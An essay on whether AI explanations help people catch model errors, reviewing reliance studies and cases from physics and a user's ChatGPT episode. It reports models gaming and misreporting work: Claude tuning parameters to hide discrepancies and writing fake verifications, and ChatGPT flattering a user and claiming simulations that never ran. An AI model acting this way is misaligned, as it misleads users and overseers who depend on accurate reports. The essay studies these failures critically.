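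To support their account, Fok and Weld classify the explanations in 29 earlier experimental results and check whether a person and an AI together did better than either did alone. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of the results, and in all five the person and AI did better together. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three they did equally well when people saw the AI's answer and its confidence without any explanation.

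The newer experiments fit this account fairly well. A law-school question contains the argument that the explanation discusses, so a student can compare the two mostly by reading carefully. But an explanation of an entrance-exam problem depends on facts and methods that the problem does not state. Fok and Weld add that people can verify an answer only if they know enough to recognise a good one.

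The results by familiarity partly support that condition. One-sided explanations raised the share of correct judgements by almost 14 percentage points among people who might have solved the problem, but by less than 5 among those who could not. Traces and arguments for and against also helped the first group more, but summaries did the opposite. There were too few judgements to be sure of any of these differences.

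### Answers that nobody can check

If Fok and Weld are right, explanations should be of little use for predictions, where nothing in the text can settle the answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions with 320 people. Participants read a few facts about a person and judged whether that person earned more than a certain amount, or whether a student would pass a course. All saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

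None of the explanations made people measurably more accurate. People followed the model more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. Explanations meant to be extremely persuasive had less effect on how often people followed the model, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off. The researchers planned the tests of accuracy and overall reliance in advance, but separated right from wrong predictions only in a later, exploratory analysis.

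A field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovations, involved more experienced judges. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) describes how 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 early-stage proposals. Some worked alone, some saw a model's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The rationales made evaluators follow the model more often. According to the paper's conference abstract, both groups with AI did better than the evaluators working alone, but the rationales did not improve the decisions further.

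A later version of the study, from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington, is less favourable. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not. Evaluators who saw rationales were especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, including proposals that an independent expert panel would have kept. The researchers attribute this to "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

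In this experiment, a decision counted as wrong if it disagreed with the expert panel. That is a reasonable standard for screening proposals, but nobody knew which of them would eventually succeed. The evaluators could compare a rationale with the proposal and might have caught a misdescription, but they had no equivalent of the path drawn in the maze to confirm the recommendation itself. Much of the advice people ask for in unfamiliar fields, such as which of two databases will suit a growing business, has the same problem.

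### Where the account runs into difficulty

Some results fit Fok and Weld's account less easily. Cohen and colleagues used visual puzzles as well as the law-school questions. In these puzzles, people work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes and choose the missing panel. In one experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. The explanation was either written or a heatmap, an image marking the areas that had most influenced the AI's answer. The students got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Only their confidence rose after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

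The students could see the shapes the whole time, so they could check a written rule against them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning words back into shapes takes a lot of effort. The quality of the explanations may also have affected the results, because the model that wrote them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles.

Fok and Weld also consider effort. They say an explanation helps by making verification take less of it. One experiment they cite in support is a maze study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that, in the group's research, changing the effort and benefits of engaging with an explanation could reduce overreliance. On this view, even people who are capable of checking an answer skip the check when it seems to take more effort than it is worth.

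The law-school questions pose a harder problem, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations that Bansal and colleagues wrote for such questions as not allowing verification. Being able to check everything against the question does not fully explain why students in the newer experiment did well, since participants in 2021 could do the same. The explanations may have made the difference, as ChatGPT-5 commented on every option and gave students more to compare. But this interpretation was made after the result was known, and if researchers decide whether an explanation was verifiable only after learning that it helped, no result could prove the account wrong. A proper test would first measure how easily people can check each explanation, then see whether the explanation improves their decisions.

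Even after spotting an error, a reader in an unfamiliar field may not be able to find the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into a thousand categories. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. An AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them always tell whether it is right or wrong, and when it is wrong they sort the image themselves. Avery ends up with 82% correct and Blake with 55%. Although both catch every error, their results depend almost entirely on how well they do without the AI. Similarly, the engineer might learn from an explanation that her database does not prevent lost updates, and still not know how to write the program to prevent them.

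## How far does expertise protect a reader?

Experts can check a model's explanation against what they already know, so they should catch errors that newcomers miss. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025) with 623 people with no medical background, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. All of them diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. The study appeared in Nature Medicine on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

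Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, three similar photographs, or a written explanation. The researchers varied whether participants answered before or after seeing the diagnosis.

### Lay people judging moles

Each lay participant judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They had first read a short lesson on the usual signs of melanoma, such as an irregular border. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two.

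On average, the AI's help raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of help.

| What the reader saw | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

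Written explanations raised overall accuracy the most, but they did so by making people follow the AI more often. Because there were only two possible answers, the 21.1-point loss in accuracy on the AI's mistakes means people chose its wrong answers that much more often than they did without help, but they chose its right answers only 13.4 points more often. Their discrimination, the gap between how often they chose the AI's right answers and its wrong ones, therefore fell by 7.7 points, compared with 6.0 points when they saw only the diagnosis. Accuracy still rose because the AI was right five times out of six. If the same gains and losses held for a worse AI, written explanations would leave people less accurate than they were alone once the AI was wrong more than about 39% of the time.

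The evidence that written explanations mislead people more than a bare diagnosis is weaker than it looks in the table. Explanations helped more than a bare diagnosis when the AI was right and harmed more when it was wrong, but neither difference was statistically significant by itself. The two differences together were significant (p = 0.03), so people's accuracy depended more on the AI's accuracy when they read an explanation.

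A March 2024 version of GPT-4V, which newer models have long since surpassed, wrote the explanations. A separate image classifier made the diagnoses, and the researchers then gave these to GPT-4V and asked it for the reasons. The explanations were therefore one-sided, like those that Palod and colleagues tested with entrance-exam problems, and a newer model given the same instructions would also have had to justify the wrong diagnoses.

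In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation given was that one half of the mole did not match the other. According to Xu and colleagues, the explanations rarely included made-up features but often included warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. A lay reader can find some asymmetry in the photograph but doesn't know how much an ordinary mole can have.

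Lay people also paid little attention to the quality of what they read. Three dermatologists rated the written explanations, heatmaps and similar photographs for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, poorly rated written explanations still raised lay people's accuracy by roughly 9 to 12 points more than poorly rated heatmaps or photographs did.

### Physicians with little accuracy to lose

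The physicians had a much harder task. For each of 12 photographs, they typed up to three possible diagnoses, with autocomplete from a list of 445 skin diseases. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI's help, which raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever kind of help they saw.

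In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas lay people use the AI's explanation to form their initial opinion. This could be true even of physicians who seldom find the right diagnosis. A doctor may know that a rash does not look like Lyme disease without being able to say what it is.

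However, the physicians' low accuracy limits what the result can show. People who are right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 percentage points of accuracy, and they can adopt a wrong answer from the AI without losing any. Suppose a patient has the skin lymphoma, and a physician changes her diagnosis from "psoriasis" to "atopic dermatitis" because the AI suggests it. She has relied on a wrong answer, but her accuracy stays the same because her first answer was also wrong. In the lay people's task, by contrast, anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer gave up a right one.

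The physicians also did not use much of the AI's correct advice. With its help, their first diagnosis was right about a third of the time, so they ranked its correct diagnosis first in at most about 42% of the cases where it offered one. They were more willing to list it as a possibility, and at least one of their three diagnoses was right nearly 60% of the time, up from 16.1%. Part of their apparent resistance to errors may have been a general reluctance to change their leading diagnosis. Radiologists have shown a similar reluctance. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

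Physicians' accuracy rose by 17.7 points when the AI gave written explanations and by 25.8 points when it gave only a diagnosis, but the difference between these gains was not statistically significant. The explanations helped physicians recognise when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without the AI. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, explanations made lay people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

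The lay people and the physicians had different tasks as well as different expertise, so comparing their results cannot separate the effects of the two. The medical students are a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. They relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they got every photograph wrong that the AI got wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0).

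This measure also depends on skill. Someone who ignores the AI completely but is right only 11.5% of the time would still miss both of two such photographs about 78% of the time, and would count as deferential. Some of the gap between students and physicians may therefore reflect the students' lack of knowledge rather than their readiness to defer to the AI. The comparison supports the view that training protects people, but the effect is small and uncertain.

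### Answering before seeing the AI's diagnosis

The results so far come from people who answered on their own before seeing the AI's diagnosis. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned other participants to see the photograph and the AI's diagnosis together, then reconsider each answer with the AI's output hidden. Everyone therefore made two decisions about each photograph.

Seeing the AI first made almost no difference to final accuracy. Among lay people, the two groups differed by 0.5 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.6). Physicians who saw the AI first were 2.0 points more accurate, but the confidence interval ran from 9.1 points higher to 5.0 points lower.

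Seeing the AI's answer first may have made people more likely to defer to it. When the AI came first, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average among lay people and 19 points higher among physicians who read written explanations, but neither increase was statistically significant in the preprint's analysis. Columbia DBMI nevertheless presents the physicians' increase as a weak point in their expertise, and Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. That advice is still reasonable, since judging first did not measurably reduce accuracy in either group.

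This advice is harder to follow in an unfamiliar field because it assumes the reader can form her own view. A layperson could form one after a short lesson on moles, but the engineer with the booking program had no basis for predicting how MySQL would behave.

### Experts who left errors in place

The physicians may have missed some of the AI's errors because the cases were hard. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment without that difficulty, involving 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, with its five answers already marked correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong, because either four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, or only one was correct and the fair grade was 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and the others read that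 an AI had. All the teachers then gave their own grade.

When the original grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave grades that were on average 1.38 points away from the fair grade, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers put the increase at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the original grade was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people see a strict AI as competent but don't give a lenient one the same credit.

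The AI label explains only a small part of the remaining error. The original grade was three points off, and even teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up almost 1.5 points from the fair grade. Some may have departed from the checklist on purpose, as teachers commented that they also consider illness, learning difficulties and a student's circumstances at home. But the labels were assigned at random, so these considerations do not explain why teachers kept a harsh grade more often when they thought it came from an AI than from a colleague.

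Monash Business School emphasises that younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to the harsh AI grades. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap. The teachers also received no explanation of the grade, so the experiment shows how a label affects experts but not whether a written argument would have made them more or less careful.

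Relying on AI has also led business consultants into errors on work they could do well without it. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group. The researchers designed one task, a business case, to be too hard for GPT-4, the model the consultants used. Solving it required combining spreadsheet figures with information from interviews. According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), 84.5% of the consultants who worked without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had GPT-4.

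The consultants could normally solve this case themselves, but it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. About one in five of them apparently gave up a conclusion they would otherwise have reached, or never did the work that would have led to it. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better results, so they had good reason to trust it in general and little sign that this case was different. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models might well solve the case, but the experiment is still evidence of what skilled people do when a model fails at something they would normally get right.

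Some experts do challenge a model, but its reply can make the error harder to reject. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants from the same firm. When they questioned the model's analysis, it responded with more arguments and appeals to its credibility and to emotion instead of reconsidering. An expert in the subject can check these arguments against the evidence, but a newcomer who asks "Are you sure?" may only get a more persuasive version of the same mistake.

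### Distance from the field

Someone from a neighbouring field may know enough of what a specialist knows to do part of a task. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI helps people less as their own work gets further from the task. Their experiment compared three groups of employees at IG, a British financial technology company. According to Fortune (2026), web analysts regularly wrote articles for the company's site, marketing specialists did related work but seldom wrote articles, and data scientists and software developers did nothing similar.

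In one experiment, marketers using AI nearly matched the regular writers at coming up with ideas for articles, according to Business Report's *The ‘AI wall’ is real, and it’s limiting what workers can do*. Expertise still mattered in writing the articles, and the developers, who were furthest from the field, gained little. The experiment involved only 78 employees, according to Bob Morris' *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts*, and it measured the quality of their work, which is only indirect evidence of how well they could judge the AI's. But a person has to see what is wrong with a model's draft to improve it, and the developers may have lacked the knowledge to do that.

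The same gap appears in the sciences, even between people with similar levels of education. In *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues had specialists write difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the same field answered 65% of them correctly. Equally qualified people from other fields answered 34% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The question writers earned bonuses when specialists answered correctly and outsiders did not, so the gap is probably wider than it would be for ordinary questions.

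The benchmark's creators wanted questions on which people would one day have to supervise models that knew more than they did, and that has since happened. GPT-4 answered 39% of the questions correctly in 2023, but by late 2025 leading models were scoring above 90% on Diamond, a set of 198 of the benchmark's hardest and most reliable questions. At that level, the benchmark no longer distinguishes well between leading models.

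In 2023, a specialist could often check a model by answering the question herself and comparing the results, but that now works less well. Suppose a specialist is right 75% of the time, a model is right 92% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The model will be right and the specialist wrong about four times as often as the reverse. So when they disagree, she has little reason to reject the model's answer unless she finds a mistake in it.

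Finding a mistake can be easier than answering the question from scratch, so a specialist may still judge explanations well when they come from a model that outscores her. GPQA does not measure this, since its participants answered questions and did not review anyone's reasoning. The outsiders' results are a stronger warning, because after half an hour of searching they scored only nine points above guessing. An explanation might help them by giving them specific claims to look up, but they would still need to know which claims the answer depends on.

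### Using a model to learn the field

An outsider can try to close this gap by learning the subject, and many people now do so with a model's help. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what people learn this way. They recruited 52 mostly junior programmers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. The programmers all completed the same coding tasks with Trio, half with an AI assistant and half without. Both groups then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

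The programmers who used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on the questions about finding faults, which come closest to testing the skill needed to check a model's code. Those who used the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner on average, and the difference was not statistically significant. The programmers without it ran into more errors during the tasks and had to work out the causes themselves, which may be why they were better at finding faults afterwards.

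People in the assistant group used it in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin identified 12 who learned little, with average quiz scores below 40%. Some of these had the assistant write all the code, some started on their own but handed over more and more of the work, and others repeatedly asked it to find and fix errors in their code. Another 12 used the assistant in ways associated with average scores of 65% or more. Seven of them asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, three asked for explanations along with the code, and two had the assistant write the code and then asked questions until they understood it.

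The programmers who asked about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those who had worked without AI, and they were among the fastest to finish. This suggests that a model can help people learn to check it, as long as they keep doing the reasoning. The evidence is tentative because participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. Each pattern of use also included only two to seven people, and the quiz came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much they remembered a month later.

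The assistant ran on GPT-4o and could produce correct code for both tasks, so people who studied its explanations were learning from a mostly reliable source. The experiment did not test what happens when an explanation is wrong. The engineer with the booking program also asked a conceptual question, about what Repeatable Read guarantees, but the answer she learned from described PostgreSQL, and she was using MySQL.

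## How have such errors been missed and found in practice?

The researchers in these experiments knew in advance which answers were wrong, but everyday users don't. Their errors may be found only when someone looks for them, as happened in three well-documented cases from 2025. A physicist published a paper built on a model's idea, another physicist supervised a model through a long calculation, and a recruiter with no mathematical training came to believe he had made a discovery. Newer models have since surpassed the ones these people used, so the cases are better evidence of how people miss errors than of how often current models make them.

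### A physics paper built on GPT-5's idea

In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Stephen Hsu of Michigan State University describes testing models by asking them about his own 2014 paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics, a subject he knew well. OpenAI's GPT-5 summarised the paper perfectly and then proposed a new way to study the subject. Hsu developed the proposal into an article, which Physics Letters B published after peer review. He thinks it is the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI.

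In quantum mechanics, an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how a system's state changes over time. The standard theory is linear, meaning the Hamiltonian does not depend on the state, but it does in nonlinear versions such as one Steven Weinberg proposed in 1989. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, asks which of these nonlinear versions conflict with relativity.

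According to relativity, there is no single correct way to divide spacetime into successive moments, so a theory's predictions must not depend on how one divides it. GPT-5 suggested using a formalism by the physicists Tomonaga and Schwinger, in which the present can advance at one place at a time. Take two places, *x* and *y*, too far apart for light to pass between them in the time available. Advancing the present at *x* and then at *y* has to give the same state as advancing it at *y* and then at *x*. If *H* is the ordinary part of the Hamiltonian at each place and *N* is the part that depends on the state, this requires

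[*H*ₓ + *N*ₓ, *H*ᵧ + *N*ᵧ] + *iħ*(δᵧ*N*ₓ − δₓ*N*ᵧ) = 0,

where [*A*, *B*] stands for *AB* − *BA* and *ħ* is a constant. The first term is zero if operators at distant places give the same result in either order, a condition that physicists call microcausality. The second is zero if advancing the present at one place leaves the state-dependent part at the other place unchanged.

The paper applies this test to three nonlinear theories. In a local version of Weinberg's theory, the extra part of the Hamiltonian at each place is proportional to the average value of some quantity there. This theory passes if microcausality holds. In the other two, the extra part depends on averages elsewhere, and both fail. One of these is a model by Kaplan and Rajendran, who designed it to avoid faster-than-light influences by using only averages from each place's past.

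The result for Weinberg's theory is awkward because physicists have known since about 1990 that the theory allows faster-than-light signals. The paper later argues that nonlinear evolution destroys microcausality, in which case Weinberg's theory would also fail.

### Oppenheim's objection

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, argues that the criterion tests for the wrong property. In *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he compares the paper's three theories with linear ones. He calls a theory local if the Hamiltonian at each place involves only quantities at that place.

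| Theory | Linear? | Local? | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantum field theory | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Linear theory that couples distant places | Yes | No | Fails |
| Weinberg's theory | No | Yes | Passes if microcausality holds |
| Nonlinear theory using averages from other places | No | No | Fails |
| Kaplan and Rajendran's model | No | No | Fails |

Every local theory passes and every nonlocal one fails, whether or not it is linear. GPT-5 had treated locality and linearity as one concept.

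Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had found the real obstacle 35 years earlier. Suppose Alice and Bob each have one of two entangled particles, whose spins always turn out to be opposite. Before anyone measures them, Bob is equally likely to get +1 or −1, so his average is 0. Weinberg's extra term is proportional to that average, so it is also 0. If Alice now measures her particle and gets +1, Bob's average becomes −1, and the extra term appears in his Hamiltonian at once, however far away he is. Gisin showed that two people could use this kind of effect to communicate faster than light. GPT-5's criterion leaves out both entanglement and measurement, so it cannot detect the problem.

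Many reviewers missed the error in physicist Steve Hsu's paper. Hsu had some AI models propose steps and others check them. The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* lists the models as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, with DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 added for the final rounds. Hsu had published on the subject before, and the journal's referees accepted the result. The paper's acknowledgements say that he used AI "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work", so someone who read only the paper would have had little reason to look harder at its central idea.

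Oppenheim missed the error at first too. He originally called the paper unnecessary and wrote that he had no reason to believe it was wrong, in *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), a post on his blog, superposer. On 7 December, after a closer look, he added that the criterion had nothing to do with the problem it was supposed to solve. He also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper. None found the flaw until he pointed it out, and GPT-5.1 then responded that his challenge was "exactly the right one".

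To find the error, Oppenheim had to know why nonlinear theories conflict with relativity and try the criterion on theories that were not in the paper. An outsider who knew only that physicists had already ruled out Weinberg's theory could have looked up how the new test handled it, and would have found that everything depended on the extra argument about microcausality. Tao's remark that models cheat to reach a goal is another reason to suspect that argument. But the outsider could not have judged whether it was sound. Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, examined it in *AI's First Physics Paper* and could say only that it was inconclusive and that he strongly suspected microcausality would survive.

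### Hsu's reply and the later papers

Hsu replied in a comment under Oppenheim's post. He agreed that it might be very hard to make quantum mechanics nonlinear in a satisfactory way, but he thought the nonlinear theories that physicists still propose deserved a closer look using quantum field theory. He also pointed out that Kaplan and Rajendran's model fails the new test, although they believe it escapes Gisin and Polchinski's analysis, and suggested that the test may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks.

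This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the paper was unnecessary. But it does not show that the test detects nonlinearity, because Kaplan and Rajendran's model is also nonlocal and would fail on Oppenheim's account too. Kajuri agrees that the test detects only nonlocality, but thinks it could still help rule out models like Kaplan and Rajendran's, where the nonlocality is hidden in how the Hamiltonian depends on the state.

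Kajuri also raised a different problem. In the late 1990s, Torre and Varadarajan showed that the Tomonaga–Schwinger approach generally breaks down in more than two dimensions, even for the simplest field. Their paper has more than 100 citations, but GPT-5 did not connect it with the proposal. Hsu replied that the breakdown concerns evolution between distant moments, whereas his conditions concern very small steps. He and Kajuri did not settle the point.

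Lajos Diósi of the Wigner Research Center in Budapest then found a mistake in the argument about microcausality. Hsu had reasoned that no single transformation describes how every state evolves in a nonlinear theory, so distant operators might stop giving the same result in either order. In his *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026), Diósi replies that each starting state has a suitable transformation, which preserves microcausality, so Weinberg's theory passes the test. He also applied the method in Hsu's paper to an ordinary linear theory and got the impossible result that averages never change over time. His *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (September 2026) gives a more general proof.

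Oppenheim thinks the test is flawed because it passes Weinberg's theory, which he says violates relativity. Diósi thinks the theory should pass because its equation doesn't depend on how one divides spacetime. In his view, the faster-than-light signals arise only when someone makes a measurement.

By November 2026, Fedida and Kent were treating the matter as settled. In *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026), they write that later papers had rebutted Hsu's analysis and shown that the criterion depends on locality. Kent had discussed the subject with Oppenheim, so their verdict is not fully independent. Fedida and Kent also propose their own nonlinear theory, in which gravity at each place depends on states in its past. They argue that it passes the test because advancing the present at a distant place cannot change that past. If the same reasoning applies to Kaplan and Rajendran's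 model, Hsu was wrong about that model too.

Four physicists have therefore rejected the paper's main claim in papers of their own, and Hsu does not appear to have published a formal reply. The objection looks sound, although specialists took months to find exactly which step was wrong. According to The Decoder, Hsu had himself warned that even PhD students who use AI in frontier research are likely to produce a lot of "subtly incorrect output".

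### A calculation that looked finished after three days

Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, expected mistakes from the start when he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. He describes the project in *Vibe physics* (2026). He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself. It involved the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The usual approximations fail at one point in its distribution, and Schwartz wanted a better prediction there.

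Schwartz allowed himself to give Claude only written instructions. He could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, though he could pass on work by GPT and Gemini. The three models drew up a plan with 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote that it was ready for the second stage after finishing only seven of the 14 tasks in the first.

By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. It looked professional, and the plots matched expectations. When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors that made them differ. When he questioned a term containing the logarithm of 3, Claude admitted that it had been "masking the problem".

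After a couple more days of corrections, Claude could find no more errors when Schwartz asked it to look, but serious ones remained. Schwartz had asked for a plot with an uncertainty band around the curve, based on three standard sources of variation. Claude had left one out because it judged it too large, and had then altered the curve to make it smoother. Schwartz concluded that he would have to check every step himself.

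Claude also reported checks that it hadn't done. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas agreed with simpler calculations, it wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. Elsewhere, it asserted without derivation that a quantity grew in proportion to the energy of the radiation. Schwartz thought the setup looked wrong and told it to start again from first principles. It then found that the relationship was quadratic.

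The worst error was in the formula that all the later results depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not notice at first because the formula looked natural, and once he became suspicious, he needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. He then told Claude which part was wrong and what to derive instead, and Claude corrected it. He writes that Claude could not have found the mistake alone because it kept convincing itself that the formula was right.

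Cross-checks that are standard in the field each exposed more errors in the equations or the code. One check tests whether the prediction depends on an arbitrary energy scale that physicists introduce during the calculation, which it should not. Another expands the new formula to see whether it reproduces results from simpler methods. Claude did not know which checks to make, but once Schwartz named one, Claude could do it in about five minutes.

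He also found it useful to have GPT and Gemini check the calculations. The models caught each other's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude could not. But in a few places all three missed the same terms, so their agreement did not guarantee a correct result. For example, none of them seemed able to apply a common convention for removing infinities, which left a stray logarithm of 4π in the results.

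### Which of these errors could an outsider have caught?

Some of the errors in Schwartz's account took knowledge of physics to catch, while others mainly took patience. The right-hand column is a judgement about what a reader would have needed to catch each one, since no outsider supervised the same calculation.

| Error | What a reader would have needed to catch it |
|---|---|
| Seven of 14 tasks skipped | The task list |
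| Formulas in the draft that differed from Claude's notes | The draft and the notes |
| "Verification" with coefficients that were not in the paper | The paper |
| One source of uncertainty left out of the plot | The original request and some ability to read code |
| A relationship asserted without a derivation | A request to show every step, then enough physics to judge it |
| Central formula copied from another system | Knowledge of why the two systems differ |
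| Terms that all three models missed | Knowledge of the convention |

A careful outsider could have caught the first four errors by comparing one document with another. This would have been worth doing, since invented coefficients in a verification are good reason to distrust the rest. But it would not have made the paper correct. An outsider who kept asking Claude to check the paper until it found nothing more to fix would have stopped with the central formula still wrong.

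Pressing Claude harder might not have helped either. Schwartz found that if he pushed it hard on a point, it would eventually give the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it could justify that answer. An expert can recognise when this happens, but an outsider who keeps questioning a correct formula might end up with a wrong one and think it was an improvement.

The final plot looks much like the one Claude had faked, and Schwartz trusts it only because of the cross-checks. An outsider might have learned of those checks from a textbook or a specialist, and Claude could have run them, but she would still have had to determine whether it had really run them.

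Anthropic published the account, and Schwartz is enthusiastic about the company's model. He estimates that the calculation would have taken him three to five months without AI. Because the source is favorable to the model, his descriptions of its failures are more believable, though they come from one person's project with one model.

### A discovery that never existed

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, had not finished high school, and he told ChatGPT so when it began to praise his mathematical ideas. The New York Times first reported his story in the summer of 2025, and he later described it to NPR in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). He has sued OpenAI, and the *Amended Complaint* (2025), which the Tech Justice Law Project has posted online, gives one side's case but quotes at length from what ChatGPT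 wrote.

In May 2025, Brooks asked ChatGPT for a simple explanation of pi and got a correct one. Later in the conversation, he remarked that the usual mathematical methods seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", and ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. Together they developed a theory in which numbers are not fixed but "emerge" over time, which ChatGPT named "chronoarithmics". When he asked for proof, ChatGPT ran what it described as successful simulations, then told him that the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private messages.

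Brooks did question ChatGPT's claims, but he took all of his checks to ChatGPT itself. According to the complaint, he asked it for a reality check more than 50 times in four weeks. He asked whether he sounded delusional, and whether the theory existed only within their conversation. ChatGPT replied that he had cracked 1024-bit encryption keys, and that the hours he had spent fixing code proved the work was real. Fortune (2025) reports that the conversation lasted 300 hours and ran to more than a million words.

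At ChatGPT's urging, Brooks warned the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other organisations about the danger. None of them replied. ChatGPT told him that they were silent because the discoveries were so serious, and the complaint says he became more worried and paranoid. He told NPR that the silence also first made him doubt the discovery.

He then described the discoveries to Google's Gemini, which had not been part of the earlier conversation, and it put the chance that they were real at close to zero. After asking Gemini and other chatbots for more feedback, he confronted ChatGPT. It defended its claims at first but eventually, about three weeks into the episode, replied that none of it was real.

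He didn't need to understand any mathematics to learn from the silence or Gemini's answer, but neither identified a mistake in the theory. He had exchanged one model's judgement for another's, and was lucky with the second. When Oppenheim gave a later version of Gemini the flawed physics paper, it called the work a breakthrough until he told it about the earlier research.

Brooks could have tested the claim about encryption more directly, again without understanding the theory. A friend could have created a new 1024-bit key, kept the secret half and given him the public half. If his program could not recover the secret half, that would have been strong evidence against its claimed ability to crack such keys, whatever ChatGPT said about its simulations. The test would have worked only if the friend, rather than ChatGPT, judged the result.

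A cryptographer would probably have doubted ChatGPT's claims within minutes, whereas experts took hours or longer to find the errors in the two physics projects. This difference doesn't show that model errors became subtler during 2025. According to the complaint, Brooks used GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but Hsu and Schwartz also asked harder questions and knew enough to reject cruder mistakes. The oldest and newest of these models shared one failure. GPT-4o told Brooks that his simulations had worked, and seven months later Claude Opus 4.5 told Schwartz that it had verified formulas it had never checked.

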